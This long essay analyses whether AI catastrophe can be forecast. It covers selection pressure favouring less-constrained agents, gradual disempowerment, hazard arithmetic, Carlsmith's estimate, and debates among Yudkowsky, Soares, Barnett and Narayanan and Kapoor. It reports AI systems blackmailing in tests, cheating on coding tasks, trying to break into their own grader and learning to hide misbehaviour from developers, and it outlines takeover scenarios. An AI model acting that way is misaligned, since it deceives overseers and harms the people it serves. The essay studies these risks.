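If one company tells its agent not to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking the law, the rival's agent has every option the first has and more. It will therefore tend to earn more wherever a profitable crime is hard to detect, and other companies then copy it. Companies also stop checking an agent's work after months without a mistake, because checking costs money. Hendrycks expects the most successful agents to be selfish, meaning only that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others. They can do this without intending to, as a cuckoo does when it exploits the birds that raise its young.

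Some simple arithmetic shows what is predictable about such a process. Let *R* be the ratio of less constrained agents to more constrained ones, and let *a* be the advantage in growth that the less constrained agents have in each generation. After *n* generations,

$$R_n = R_0(1+a)^n$$

If less constrained agents start as 1% of the total and have a 5% advantage, they reach 99% after about 190 generations. With a 50% advantage, they need only 23. At four generations a year, the slower takeover lasts nearly half a century and the faster one less than six years. Hendrycks thinks generations could shrink to minutes once AIs modify themselves. Both advantages lead to the same outcome at different times, but if the advantage *a* is negative, the less constrained agents die out.

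To foresee the end, a forecaster therefore has to know the sign of *a*, which people can influence. Courts can fine companies for what their agents do, and Hendrycks agrees that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the competitive struggle. Buyers can influence it too. Dog breeders have been very successful at selecting for good behaviour, partly because owners soon find out whether a dog bites. Buyers of AI will find this harder because, as Hendrycks notes, an agent that only appears useful can also sell well. They will also have less reason to care when the harm falls on somebody else. Selection is most likely to favour bad behaviour where buyers cannot see it or do not suffer from it.

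### Losing influence without a catastrophe

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe an end that people could reach even if every AI did what its owner asked. Voting and consumer choice help explain why economies and governments serve people as well as they do, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the fact that both have always needed people. In America, workers receive about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

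If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human oversight will lose business to firms that do not, and states face similar pressure from other states. People then lose their wages and much of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention because they do not depend on their taxes.

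Trying to fix one part of this system may strain another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would solve the immediate problem of lost wages. But citizens would then depend for money on a state that no longer needed them. Companies would also have a strong incentive to spend some of their growing wealth on changing laws and public opinion in their favour.

None of these steps has to look like a disaster. People could be richer than ever while making fewer and fewer of the decisions that matter, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. The researchers think this process could plausibly end in human extinction.

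The argument gives good reasons to expect pressure on human influence, but it is less clear that the pressure would reduce that influence. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and gas, yet Norway is still a democracy. Institutions that developed while a state needed its citizens can apparently survive when it needs their taxes less. But Norway still needs people to staff its army and ministries, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if AI did those jobs too.

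*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Kraus gives a reason to doubt this. Lost jobs, scams and accidents could alarm the public long before the end and lead it to demand regulation. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the people who profit from AI will by then have more power to resist regulation.

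### When an end is easier to predict than the path

Each of these arguments involves something that pushes events towards one end despite accidents along the way. For comparison, suppose a walker moves along a line at random, with no push in either direction, and each step is independent and has a variance of 1. The variances add up, so after 100 steps the variance of the walker's position is 100 and its standard deviation is 10. To be right 95% of the time, a forecaster has to allow about 20 on either side of the starting point. That range grows the further ahead the forecaster looks.

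Now suppose that something pulls the walker back towards a fixed point *m*:

$$dX = -k(X-m)\,dt + s\,dW$$

Here *X* is the walker's position, *k* is the strength of the pull, *s* is the size of the random disturbances and *dW* is the random part of the movement in a short time *dt*. If the forecaster knows the starting position, the variance after a time *t* is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X_t) = \frac{s^2}{2k}\left(1-e^{-2kt}\right)$$

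With *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, the variance is 0.63 after one unit of time and 0.99 after five, and it never exceeds 1. The forecaster can place the walker within about 2 of *m* at any distant date, however many steps it takes to get there.

This supports only part of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim. The pull stops the uncertainty from growing, but it doesn't make the distant future easier to predict than the next moment. For the end to be easier to predict than the middle, the process must have some further feature, such as a state it cannot leave. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute has a 50% chance of decaying within a minute, which is as uncertain as a forecast can be. The chance that it has not decayed after an hour is about one in a billion billion. Extinction is also irreversible, but it is a safe forecast only if the risk stays high enough for long enough.

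The strength of the pull matters as much as its existence. If *k* is 0.005 instead of 0.5, the variance after 100 units of time is 63, not much better than the random walk's 100. A forecaster could be right that something pulls events towards *m* and still be unable to say much about where they will be in a century.

Kulveit and colleagues describe another kind of process, in which each loss of influence makes the next one easier. In the equation, this reverses the sign of the pull, which then pushes the walker away from *m*. With the same strength and disturbances as before, the variance reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. A walker who starts far to the left of *m* will almost certainly end up further left, but a small early disturbance could send one who starts close to *m* either way.

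The same feedback could therefore protect people. Citizens who still control their government can use it to defend their economic position, which helps them keep that control. The end is predictable only if society is already well to one side of the point that divides the two outcomes, and nobody knows where that point is.

Chemists can measure what drives a reaction towards its final state. AI development might be driven towards a particular outcome by a superintelligence's own plans, the commercial advantage of unscrupulous agents, or the low cost of machine labour. Nobody has measured how strong any of these forces is, or how strongly law and public opinion oppose them.

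### Whether a theory of the end must predict the middle

In a 2024 discussion of MIRI's communications strategy, Matthew Barnett, now one of Mechanize's founders, complained that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the disaster they expected. They had answered that endpoints are easier to predict than intermediate points. Barnett called this a cop-out because intermediate points are usually easier to predict.

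Other participants offered counterexamples. Chemists often know the final products of a reaction but can hardly observe the unstable compounds that form along the way. Barnett accepted this example because theory and experiment both give strong reasons to expect a chemical equilibrium. But Barnett had seen no compelling argument that AI leads to a particular equilibrium regardless of how people develop it, and added that showing everyone is dead in that equilibrium would take still more evidence. The chess example did not persuade Barnett either, who asked why all people should be on one side and all AIs on the other, and whether an AI "wins" by killing everyone or just by owning more.

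One commenter said that scientists can predict the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months ahead. Another replied that people who predict the climate of 2100 almost always predict the climate of 2040 and 2070 as well. Likewise, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, even without knowing its colour. On this view, a good theory of the end should predict something in between that rival theories do not, though it need not predict everything.

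One reply was that some correct forecasts have had no such intermediate stages. Leonardo da Vinci inferred from birds that people would be able to fly, centuries before anyone had a working aircraft, and got most of the details wrong. Barnett agreed that similar reasoning shows superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but not that the chance of disaster this century is above 80% without a global pause. Barnett understood several people at MIRI to hold that view. Barnett's own estimate was below 20%.

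Another defence was that falsifiability is a relation between theories. If the pessimists and the optimists predict the same events until it is too late, the optimists' theory is just as hard to test, and the lack of a test is no reason to prefer it. This is correct, but it also means the pessimists can't cite those events as evidence for their own theory. Another participant noted that MIRI's confidence seemed to have grown over the years. If observations had raised it, the opposite observations should have lowered it, and the theory was testable. Confidence can also grow through reasoning alone, as a mathematician's does, but then it depends entirely on the reasoning.

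### The charge of unfalsifiability

Barnett returned to the subject in November 2025 with Erdil and Besiroglu. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing AI systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement lists six groups of cases as evidence that AIs have "alien drives". In three of them, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, several models chose to kill a person in a scenario that Anthropic constructed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks. In the other three, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT flattered its users after an update, and chatbots drew people into delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all distinctly human failings, and that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky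 and Soares discount friendly behaviour because companies train chatbots to be friendly and because many hidden goals could produce the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of trying to poison everybody.

S.K. answers that some AI behaviour really is strange, such as GPT-4o's spiral-obsessed persona, which told users to post about it on Reddit. Grok's outburst followed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that it could support, and hardly any human would have reacted that way. S.K. adds that human drives would be little comfort, given how many Germans came to support the Nazis.

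The argument over what counts as alien cannot settle much, because neither side defined the word in advance. The absence of murderous plots is better evidence, but S.K. is right that no current AI could survive on its own after a takeover, so even a hostile one would have little reason to try. Suppose someone initially gives the pessimists a 50% chance of being right, and thinks that today's mostly well-behaved chatbots would be 80% likely if the pessimists are right and 95% likely if they are wrong. Seeing such chatbots should then lower that 50% to about 46%.

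Barnett and colleagues would use a much lower figure than 80%. Their best point is their claim that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee how easily developers could make language models behave in a friendly way, and afterwards maintained that their theory had always allowed for it. Unless the pessimists write down such figures beforehand, nobody can tell how much a surprise should count against them.

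*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a sensible middle position. It agrees that a credible theory needs testable predictions about earlier systems. It finds a rough common thread in the pessimists' arguments and does not treat their variety as a flaw, because the field is still young. But it is wary of giving disaster a high probability while the pessimists disagree so much.

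### What the view predicts before the end

The pessimists have made some intermediate predictions. A 2007 MIRI essay implied that an AI could earn money, charm people and prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI has since done the first two, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI followed in November 2026. But many optimists would now make these predictions about capability too. Sabien, who defends the book, says that MIRI's core predictions about misbehaviour, including deception, hacking and drives that nobody intended, are also coming true. The OpenAI agents that tried to break into their own grading program in the summer of 2026 fit this description well. But Barnett and colleagues also expect AIs to cheat on their tasks, so we can't use cases like this to decide which side is right about superintelligence.

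The two sides differ more about what happens when developers try to fix such faults. Barnett and colleagues argue that models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, found problems and patched them. Yudkowsky has allowed that patches may work this way but expects them to make the strangeness harder to see. A fall in *visible* misbehaviour is therefore compatible with both theories. A better test would be whether AIs still behave as their developers intend when they have a real chance to gain by misbehaving and believe nobody will find out. If several generations of increasingly capable AI passed such tests, the pessimists should become less confident.

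Bets could also make the disagreement precise, but the two sides have struggled to agree on terms. Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, quotes a critic who tried and failed to arrange a bet with Soares. The same critic recalls that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, tried to arrange one with Yudkowsky and got little more than a bet on how soon AI would meet a challenge based on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI won a gold medal there in July 2025, which is evidence about the speed of progress but not about whether superintelligence would kill us.

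Gradual disempowerment is easier to test, because it should be visible as it happens. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. One could turn their argument into a forecast, for example that workers' share of American GDP, which has stayed near 60% for over a century, will be below 50% by 2040. If AI could do most office work by then and the share was still 60%, that would be strong evidence against their account of how people lose economic power.

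Hendrycks's argument implies that when two agents have the same price and ability, the one with weaker constraints should gain customers, especially in work where misconduct is profitable and hard to detect. This effect could show up even sooner. If companies kept choosing the more constrained agent even in such work, the advantage *a* would be negative, and selection would favor safer AI.

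## The view that a race makes some disaster likely without showing which

A haulage company that makes its drivers work double shifts can expect more crashes, although nobody can say which driver will crash or on what road. Some people who worry about AI reason in the same way. They think that haste makes many different failures more likely, so a forecaster can expect at least one without knowing which. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, claim that events will lead to one particular end.

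*Catastrophe through Chaos* is an argument of this kind. Hobbhahn thinks AI development could go very well, but expects that any catastrophe would have no single clear cause. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak (2026), who works at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a similar guess. Barak is an optimist, but thinks that if AI does go badly, the result will most likely be a "hot mess" of many interacting problems. Barak compares this to the First World War, a four-year global conflict that none of the countries involved had intended.

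### Why haste would raise many risks at once

In Hobbhahn's scenario, the dangers grow together because they all come from AI that makes its users ten times as productive at almost every job. Such AI is worth stealing, fighting over and releasing before testing is finished. Hobbhahn expects developers to control these systems well enough to profit from them, but not to know how to control the far more capable systems that would follow within six months to three years. At least three companies would be within six months of one another, so a company that paused for half a year could be overtaken.

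Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify race dynamics as a risk amplifier. Pressure to release systems before adequate testing makes deliberate misuse, AI with the wrong goals and wider damage to society more likely and more severe.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can lead to a fault that nobody planned. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. When Airbus announced the A320neo, Boeing modified its existing 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. Larger engines changed how the 737 handled, so engineers added software that could push the nose down. They gradually gave this software more control over the plane and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty readings from that sensor led to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An observer who knew only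 that Boeing was in a hurry could have predicted pressure to cut corners, but not that the sensor would be the problem.

Armed forces feel a similar pressure to let machines respond to attacks, because a side that waits for a human decision may lose to one that does not. Automated systems already react to one another in financial markets. In the Flash Crash of 2010, trading algorithms amplified an ordinary fall in share prices and erased about a trillion dollars in market value within minutes. Prices soon recovered, but cities hit in an automated exchange of missiles would not. If a false alarm set off the exchange, no officer would be there to recognize the mistake, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

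### Accidents that nobody can specify

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed a general theory of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow calls a system complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. A system is tightly coupled when one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, even if everybody tries hard to be safe, because there are too many combinations of small faults to check. If 100 parts can each fail, there are 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 groups of three.

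Perrow's main example was the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. As Barkett and colleagues describe it, a relief valve stuck open and the instruments gave confusing, partly contradictory readings. The operators had trained for expected faults but not for this combination, and part of the reactor core melted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) extends the theory to AI, warning that in complex, tightly coupled systems, small failures can combine into a catastrophe even when each component seems to work as intended.

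Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, think people overstate the importance of unforeseeable interactions. They argue that before most famous disasters somebody knew about the hazard, but organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, for example, engineers warned NASA that cold weather could make the seals in the shuttle's rockets fail, but managers overruled them.

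The right warning is easier to pick out after a disaster than before it. A large organisation hears many warnings, most of them about accidents that never happen, so somebody can know of a hazard that still surprises the people in charge. The argument that haste makes disaster likely holds whether or not anyone knew of the hazard, because an organisation in a hurry is worse both at finding unknown faults and at listening to people who report known ones.

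Neither account predicts how bad the accident will be. The accident that inspired Perrow's theory ended in a partial meltdown, not mass death. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of existential risk from hypothetical future AI, which they think distracts from how harm arises in real systems. Their cases are good evidence that haste leads to accidents, but offer little support for the claim about outcome.

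### Adding up the routes

Suppose there are ten ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe this century, and each has a 5% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The total is 40%, although each route on its own will probably not happen. But the ten routes may not be independent, and the total depends heavily on how they are related:

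| How the ten routes are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| No two of them can both happen | 50% |
| They are independent | 40% |
| There is a 10% chance of a reckless world in which each has a 50% chance; otherwise none can happen | 10% |
| They all happen together or not at all | 5% |

Each route has a 5% chance in every row, so the fall from 50% to 5% comes entirely from the assumption about how the routes are related.

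People who blame the race for all ten dangers are giving them a common cause. For any given set of individual risks, a common cause makes the total smaller, but only while people are unsure whether the cause is present. Someone who is already confident that the companies will race, as Hobbhahn is, should estimate all ten risks on that assumption, and the routes may then be nearly independent. Other common causes remain uncertain, such as how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that institutions which depend on the same AI models or infrastructure could fail together.

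Haste also affects the size of each risk. If slowing down reduced each of ten independent risks from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of at least one disaster would fall from 40% to 22%, and nobody would need to know which one had been avoided. Other safety measures often reduce one danger but increase another. Barak points out that restricting access to the best models makes them harder to misuse but concentrates power.

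The numbers in these examples are invented. Nobody has measured how likely any of the routes is, or how much of that likelihood is due to haste. The arithmetic shows only that small risks can add up to a large one.

### Adding up the years

The same question arises over time. If *h* is the hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe within *T* years is

$$P(T) = 1-e^{-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt}$$

With a constant hazard of 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 63% over a century and 86% over two centuries, and catastrophe is practically certain given enough time. If the hazard is 1% a year in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the total chance never exceeds about 18%, even over unlimited time. If it doubles every decade instead, the chance passes 50% within thirty years.

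All three cases begin with the same 1% but differ in whether they assume people become better or worse at preventing disasters. In 1960 C. P. Snow forecast that nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years, and he was wrong partly because he left so little room for such improvement. If the risk falls too slowly, a disaster can still become nearly certain over time, so a forecaster has to know how fast the risk is changing as well as whether it is rising or falling.

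A short race poses a different problem for the argument, because it makes a catastrophe likely only if the annual hazard is high. The period Hobbhahn considers most dangerous lasts at most three years, so the hazard would have to be above 20% a year for a catastrophe in that time to be more likely than not. A race is a reason to expect a higher hazard than there would otherwise be, but it does not show that the hazard is anywhere near that high.

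### The case that many steps must go wrong

Other estimates of the risk start from the opposite end. They take a single route to disaster and ask how many things would have to go wrong along it. The best-known example is by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a probability for each of six steps by 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier steps have happened:

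| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands how power would help it | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
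| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith reports that using low figures at every step reduces this to about 1%, while using high figures raises it to about 40%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Critics say that this method makes almost anything look unlikely, a mistake Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, so each extra step tends to push the result down. If six steps each have a true probability of 90%, the whole sequence has a 53% chance. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 80% is only slightly wrong each time but gets 26% for the sequence, about half the right answer.

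People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. If AI had just caused a trillion dollars of damage, companies would probably have ignored earlier warnings. They may well ignore this one too, so the next step would be more likely than it seems today. The disaster could also happen another way, even if one of the steps never occurred.

Carlsmith discusses all these problems and accepts that the result is a lower bound, but replies that an argument with fewer steps can hide how much it assumes. Some outcomes do require many things to happen. To check the result, Carlsmith also split the argument into three steps and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because the same person chose both sets of figures and tried to keep them consistent.

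A forecaster can produce the opposite bias by listing the things that have to go right. If survival requires six successes and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is only 26%. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that this is closer to the right way to frame the problem. It faults Carlsmith for asking how the world might avoid a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. That is a fair point about what long-term safety requires, but a list of requirements for survival is as easy to pad as a list of steps to disaster or a list of routes to it. Someone who splits "attack with an engineered virus" into attacks by states and attacks by terrorists, and gives each the original 5%, nearly doubles the estimated risk without any new evidence.

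The two approaches can be combined. Carlsmith's estimate covers AI that seeks power and leaves out the harm people might do with AI that obeys them, so it could supply the probability for one of the ten routes in the earlier calculation. Anyone who says there are many routes still has to estimate how likely each one is, usually by asking what would have to happen for it to end in disaster.

### Why a detailed story feels likelier than a broad claim

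Detailed stories can lead people to overestimate or underestimate risk. Barak imagines one version of the hot mess in which AI takes many jobs and the public turns against it. Opposition slows data centre construction, computing power becomes scarce, and terrorists use AI in an attack. The American government then restricts new models, China starts a secret programme, and one side eventually strikes first while it believes it is ahead.

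This sequence may feel more convincing than the bare statement that AI could lead to a war between great powers. It can't be more likely, because such a war happens in every future where the sequence comes true. Judging it more likely is a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. The sequence seems likely because each event gives a reason for the next and the events are easier to picture than the general statement. People mistake the story's coherence for its probability.

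A reader who notices this may overcorrect. Finding a weak link in Barak's story, such as the terrorist attack, makes that story less likely but hardly changes the probability of war by other means. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, guards against this mistake in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* by warning that the details of his scenario are very unlikely to match the future. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same warning about Sable.

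Broad claims are more likely to be true because they rule out less. The claim that haste will lead to some harm, for example, is almost certain but almost useless. Anyone who claims that a race makes *some* disaster likely therefore needs to specify how large a disaster they mean. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human control, and stress that evidence for severe disruption is not evidence for any of these. People live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave enough survivors to recover.

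### Whether small failures prevent large ones

The best reason to doubt that the hazard will stay high is that people usually repair things that break. Carlsmith expects frightening incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, and notes that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Barak wants companies to keep releasing models widely, partly because millions of users can notice faults that a secret project would miss.

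Learning from accidents could greatly reduce the risk of an irrecoverable one. Suppose each serious accident has a 5% chance of being one from which humanity cannot recover. If nobody learns anything, the chance that twenty accidents include such a disaster is 64%. If the repairs after each accident halve the chance for the next, the total risk stays below 10% however many accidents follow. About half of that risk comes from the first accident, before anyone has been able to learn.

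Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. This defeats the case for optimism only if smaller accidents come too late or people draw the wrong lesson from them.

Karnofsky's scenario shows how incidents could teach the wrong lesson, much as Yudkowsky fears patches do. AI systems fake data and steal money, and their developers train them against the misbehavior that gets caught. An executive then uses a chart of falling incidents to argue that larger models are safer, when the systems have only learned not to get caught.

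An organisation can also come to accept a fault as normal. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's engineers had repeatedly found erosion in the rocket seals, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the same process, because each model they release without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. They chose their historical cases because investigators had documented them well, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster.

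Even a correct lesson may come too late, or people may not act on it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem is still growing. Carlsmith uses this comparison to show that warnings are not enough when those who would have to pay for a solution compete with others who would not. AI companies in a race face the same problem. The race can cause more accidents and also make each company less willing to pay for repairs, so the hazard could stay high even when everybody knows what is wrong.

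### How to tell whether the hazard is rising

The simplest evidence, that no catastrophe has happened yet, is very weak. Suppose someone thinks the hazard is equally likely to be 1% a year or 0.1% a year. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. After ten such years, this person should lower the probability of the higher hazard only from 50% to about 48%.

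Smaller incidents, such as those of 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside computers, are more frequent and therefore more informative. But their number could grow just because people use AI more, so a better measure is the number of serious incidents for a given amount of use, much as airlines count accidents per flight. It would also help to know whether the worst incidents are becoming worse. For the reason Karnofsky gives, a falling rate is reassuring only if investigators could have caught misbehaviour that the AI had learned to hide.

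How developers discover faults may be more revealing than how many they discover. If they find most serious faults in their own tests and fix them before release, there is some reason to hope they will also catch the dangerous ones, but if accidents keep revealing new kinds of fault, the next kind will probably surprise them too. One can also compare repair times with the time it takes to release the next model. When repairs take longer, developers are always using lessons from one system to protect against another.

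Barak argues that once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, misalignment will probably grow or shrink with each new system. Barak thinks developers can make it shrink with enough investment. Progress in reading what goes on inside an AI would help show which is happening, because researchers would no longer have to infer its goals from its behaviour alone.

The companies now hold most of this information. Barkett and colleagues recommend a system like American aviation's, where people can report safety problems anonymously and without blame. They also want investigators who are independent of the industry and publish their findings in full, as the National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash.

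## The view that the course of AI cannot be foreseen

Better accident reports help forecasters only if the future of AI is enough like its past, which some critics doubt. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of human history, because nobody can know what people will discover. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more narrowly that nobody has good grounds for putting a number on the risk of an AI catastrophe. People also act on forecasts, which can change whether the forecasts come true.

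### Popper and the growth of knowledge

Popper opposed historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end, as Marx thought it did. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he offers what he calls a refutation. *Can we predict the future course of history?* discusses this preface. Popper argues that human history depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the future course of human history.

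The argument rests mostly on the second step, that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). Anyone who could state next year's discovery in full today would already have made it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give a similar example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

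Popper's argument is right about the content of a discovery, but less convincing about whether and when a discovery will come. In 2025, anyone could estimate the chance that AI would help to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by 2030, even though no proof was known. Merton's work on simultaneous invention also gives a reason to expect a result before anyone has it. Popper's argument therefore rules out only forecasts that depend on what the discoverers find.

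The claim about outcome is a forecast of that kind. Whether very capable AI ends in catastrophe depends partly on whether researchers find a reliable and affordable way to give it the goals they intend, and nobody can know the results of that research in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid some of the problem by limiting their forecast to AI built with anything like current techniques, but they need a second forecast that nobody will find better techniques in time. The claim about building is less vulnerable to Popper's argument, since it requires only that somebody finds some way to do it. The claim about caution does not require any particular discovery.

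### Trends, laws and stable incentives

Popper also distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Most scientific predictions are conditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and human society is none of these. Popper would therefore reject Hendrycks's comparison of AI forecasts with eclipse predictions. Astronomers had records of many earlier eclipses, but nobody has seen a society with very capable AI.

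A trend cannot replace a law, because it describes what has happened in one place over one period and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Popper says that watching a single caterpillar, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. Many forecasts about AI extend trends in computing power or test scores, and those trends continue only while investors keep paying for them.

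This objection is weaker against the race argument than against a trend line, because the race argument is a conditional prediction. If competitors face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and cannot make a binding agreement, they will hurry. Popper explicitly allows such predictions in his preface and gives economic theories as an example. Making the argument requires knowing what the competitors want and expect to gain, but not how the next AI model will work.

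To forecast the real world from there, the forecaster must also assume that the incentives will last. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that something changes them enough to end the race. The incentives then have a 73% chance of lasting three years, but only a 12% chance of lasting twenty. The change could itself come from a discovery, such as a cheap way to make AI safe or a way for inspectors to check what a rival is training. Convincing evidence that the winner would lose control of its own AI would also make winning less attractive. Stable incentives are therefore a good reply to Popper for forecasts a few years ahead, but not for forecasts several decades ahead.

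### Why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic all fail for human extinction from AI: counting similar past cases, deducing the probability from a reliable model, and pointing to a record of good forecasts.

No event has a single correct reference class. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, notes that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Proposed reference classes for extinction from AI include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these cases provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligence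 or will lose control of it. That seems right, and it helps explain why Freitas Groff's estimates varied so widely.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes says the chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds. He has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel, and is unsure only which bust contains it. Scientists can similarly estimate the chance of a giant asteroid impact, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Nobody has a comparable model of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these estimates do not address whether people would lose control of such AI.

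The remaining option is to trust somebody's judgement, and judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median trained forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, and they spent months trying, but few changed their minds.

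Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the numbers are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study its risks and to spend time with others who share the fear. The logarithmic score, which the site Metaculus uses, also pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. A forecaster torn equally between 1% and 0.01% does best to report the average, about 0.5%, which is fifty times the lower figure. This last complaint is weaker than the others, because the average is also the right figure for a policymaker to use in a cost-benefit analysis.

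### What a refusal to estimate implies

A government that declines to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and the catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. If *p* is the chance of the catastrophe without the rule, the rule is worth its cost when

$$0.1 \times p \times \$100\text{ trillion} > \$10\text{ billion}$$

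This is true for any *p* above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule because nobody knows *p* is acting as though *p* were below 0.1%, without examining that assumption.

Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably answer that nobody knows the effect of the rule either. If the rule is as likely to raise the risk by a tenth as to lower it by a tenth, its expected benefit is zero whatever *p* is, so someone can reject it without taking any view of *p*. They think restrictions on AI could easily backfire by leaving fewer companies in the market. One flaw could then affect every product built on the same model, and fewer researchers would have the access they need to find it.

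The 2024 essay says that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. But this is also a forecast, and it has no better reference class than the one Narayanan and Kapoor reject. A reader objected in the comments that anyone who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that a policy would increase it. The reader has a point, because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports doubt about restrictions but not confidence that they would do harm.

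Their second answer does not depend on forecasting. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company is free to use a guess about extinction in its own planning, but a government owes the public an explanation. This is a serious argument about who has to prove what, but it is less decisive than it looks, because people who would bear the risk could just as reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible.

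*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, defends stated probabilities because they let everyone see who is consistently accurate about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this works for milestones such as test scores, but they do not think it works for extinction.

### Preparing for surprises

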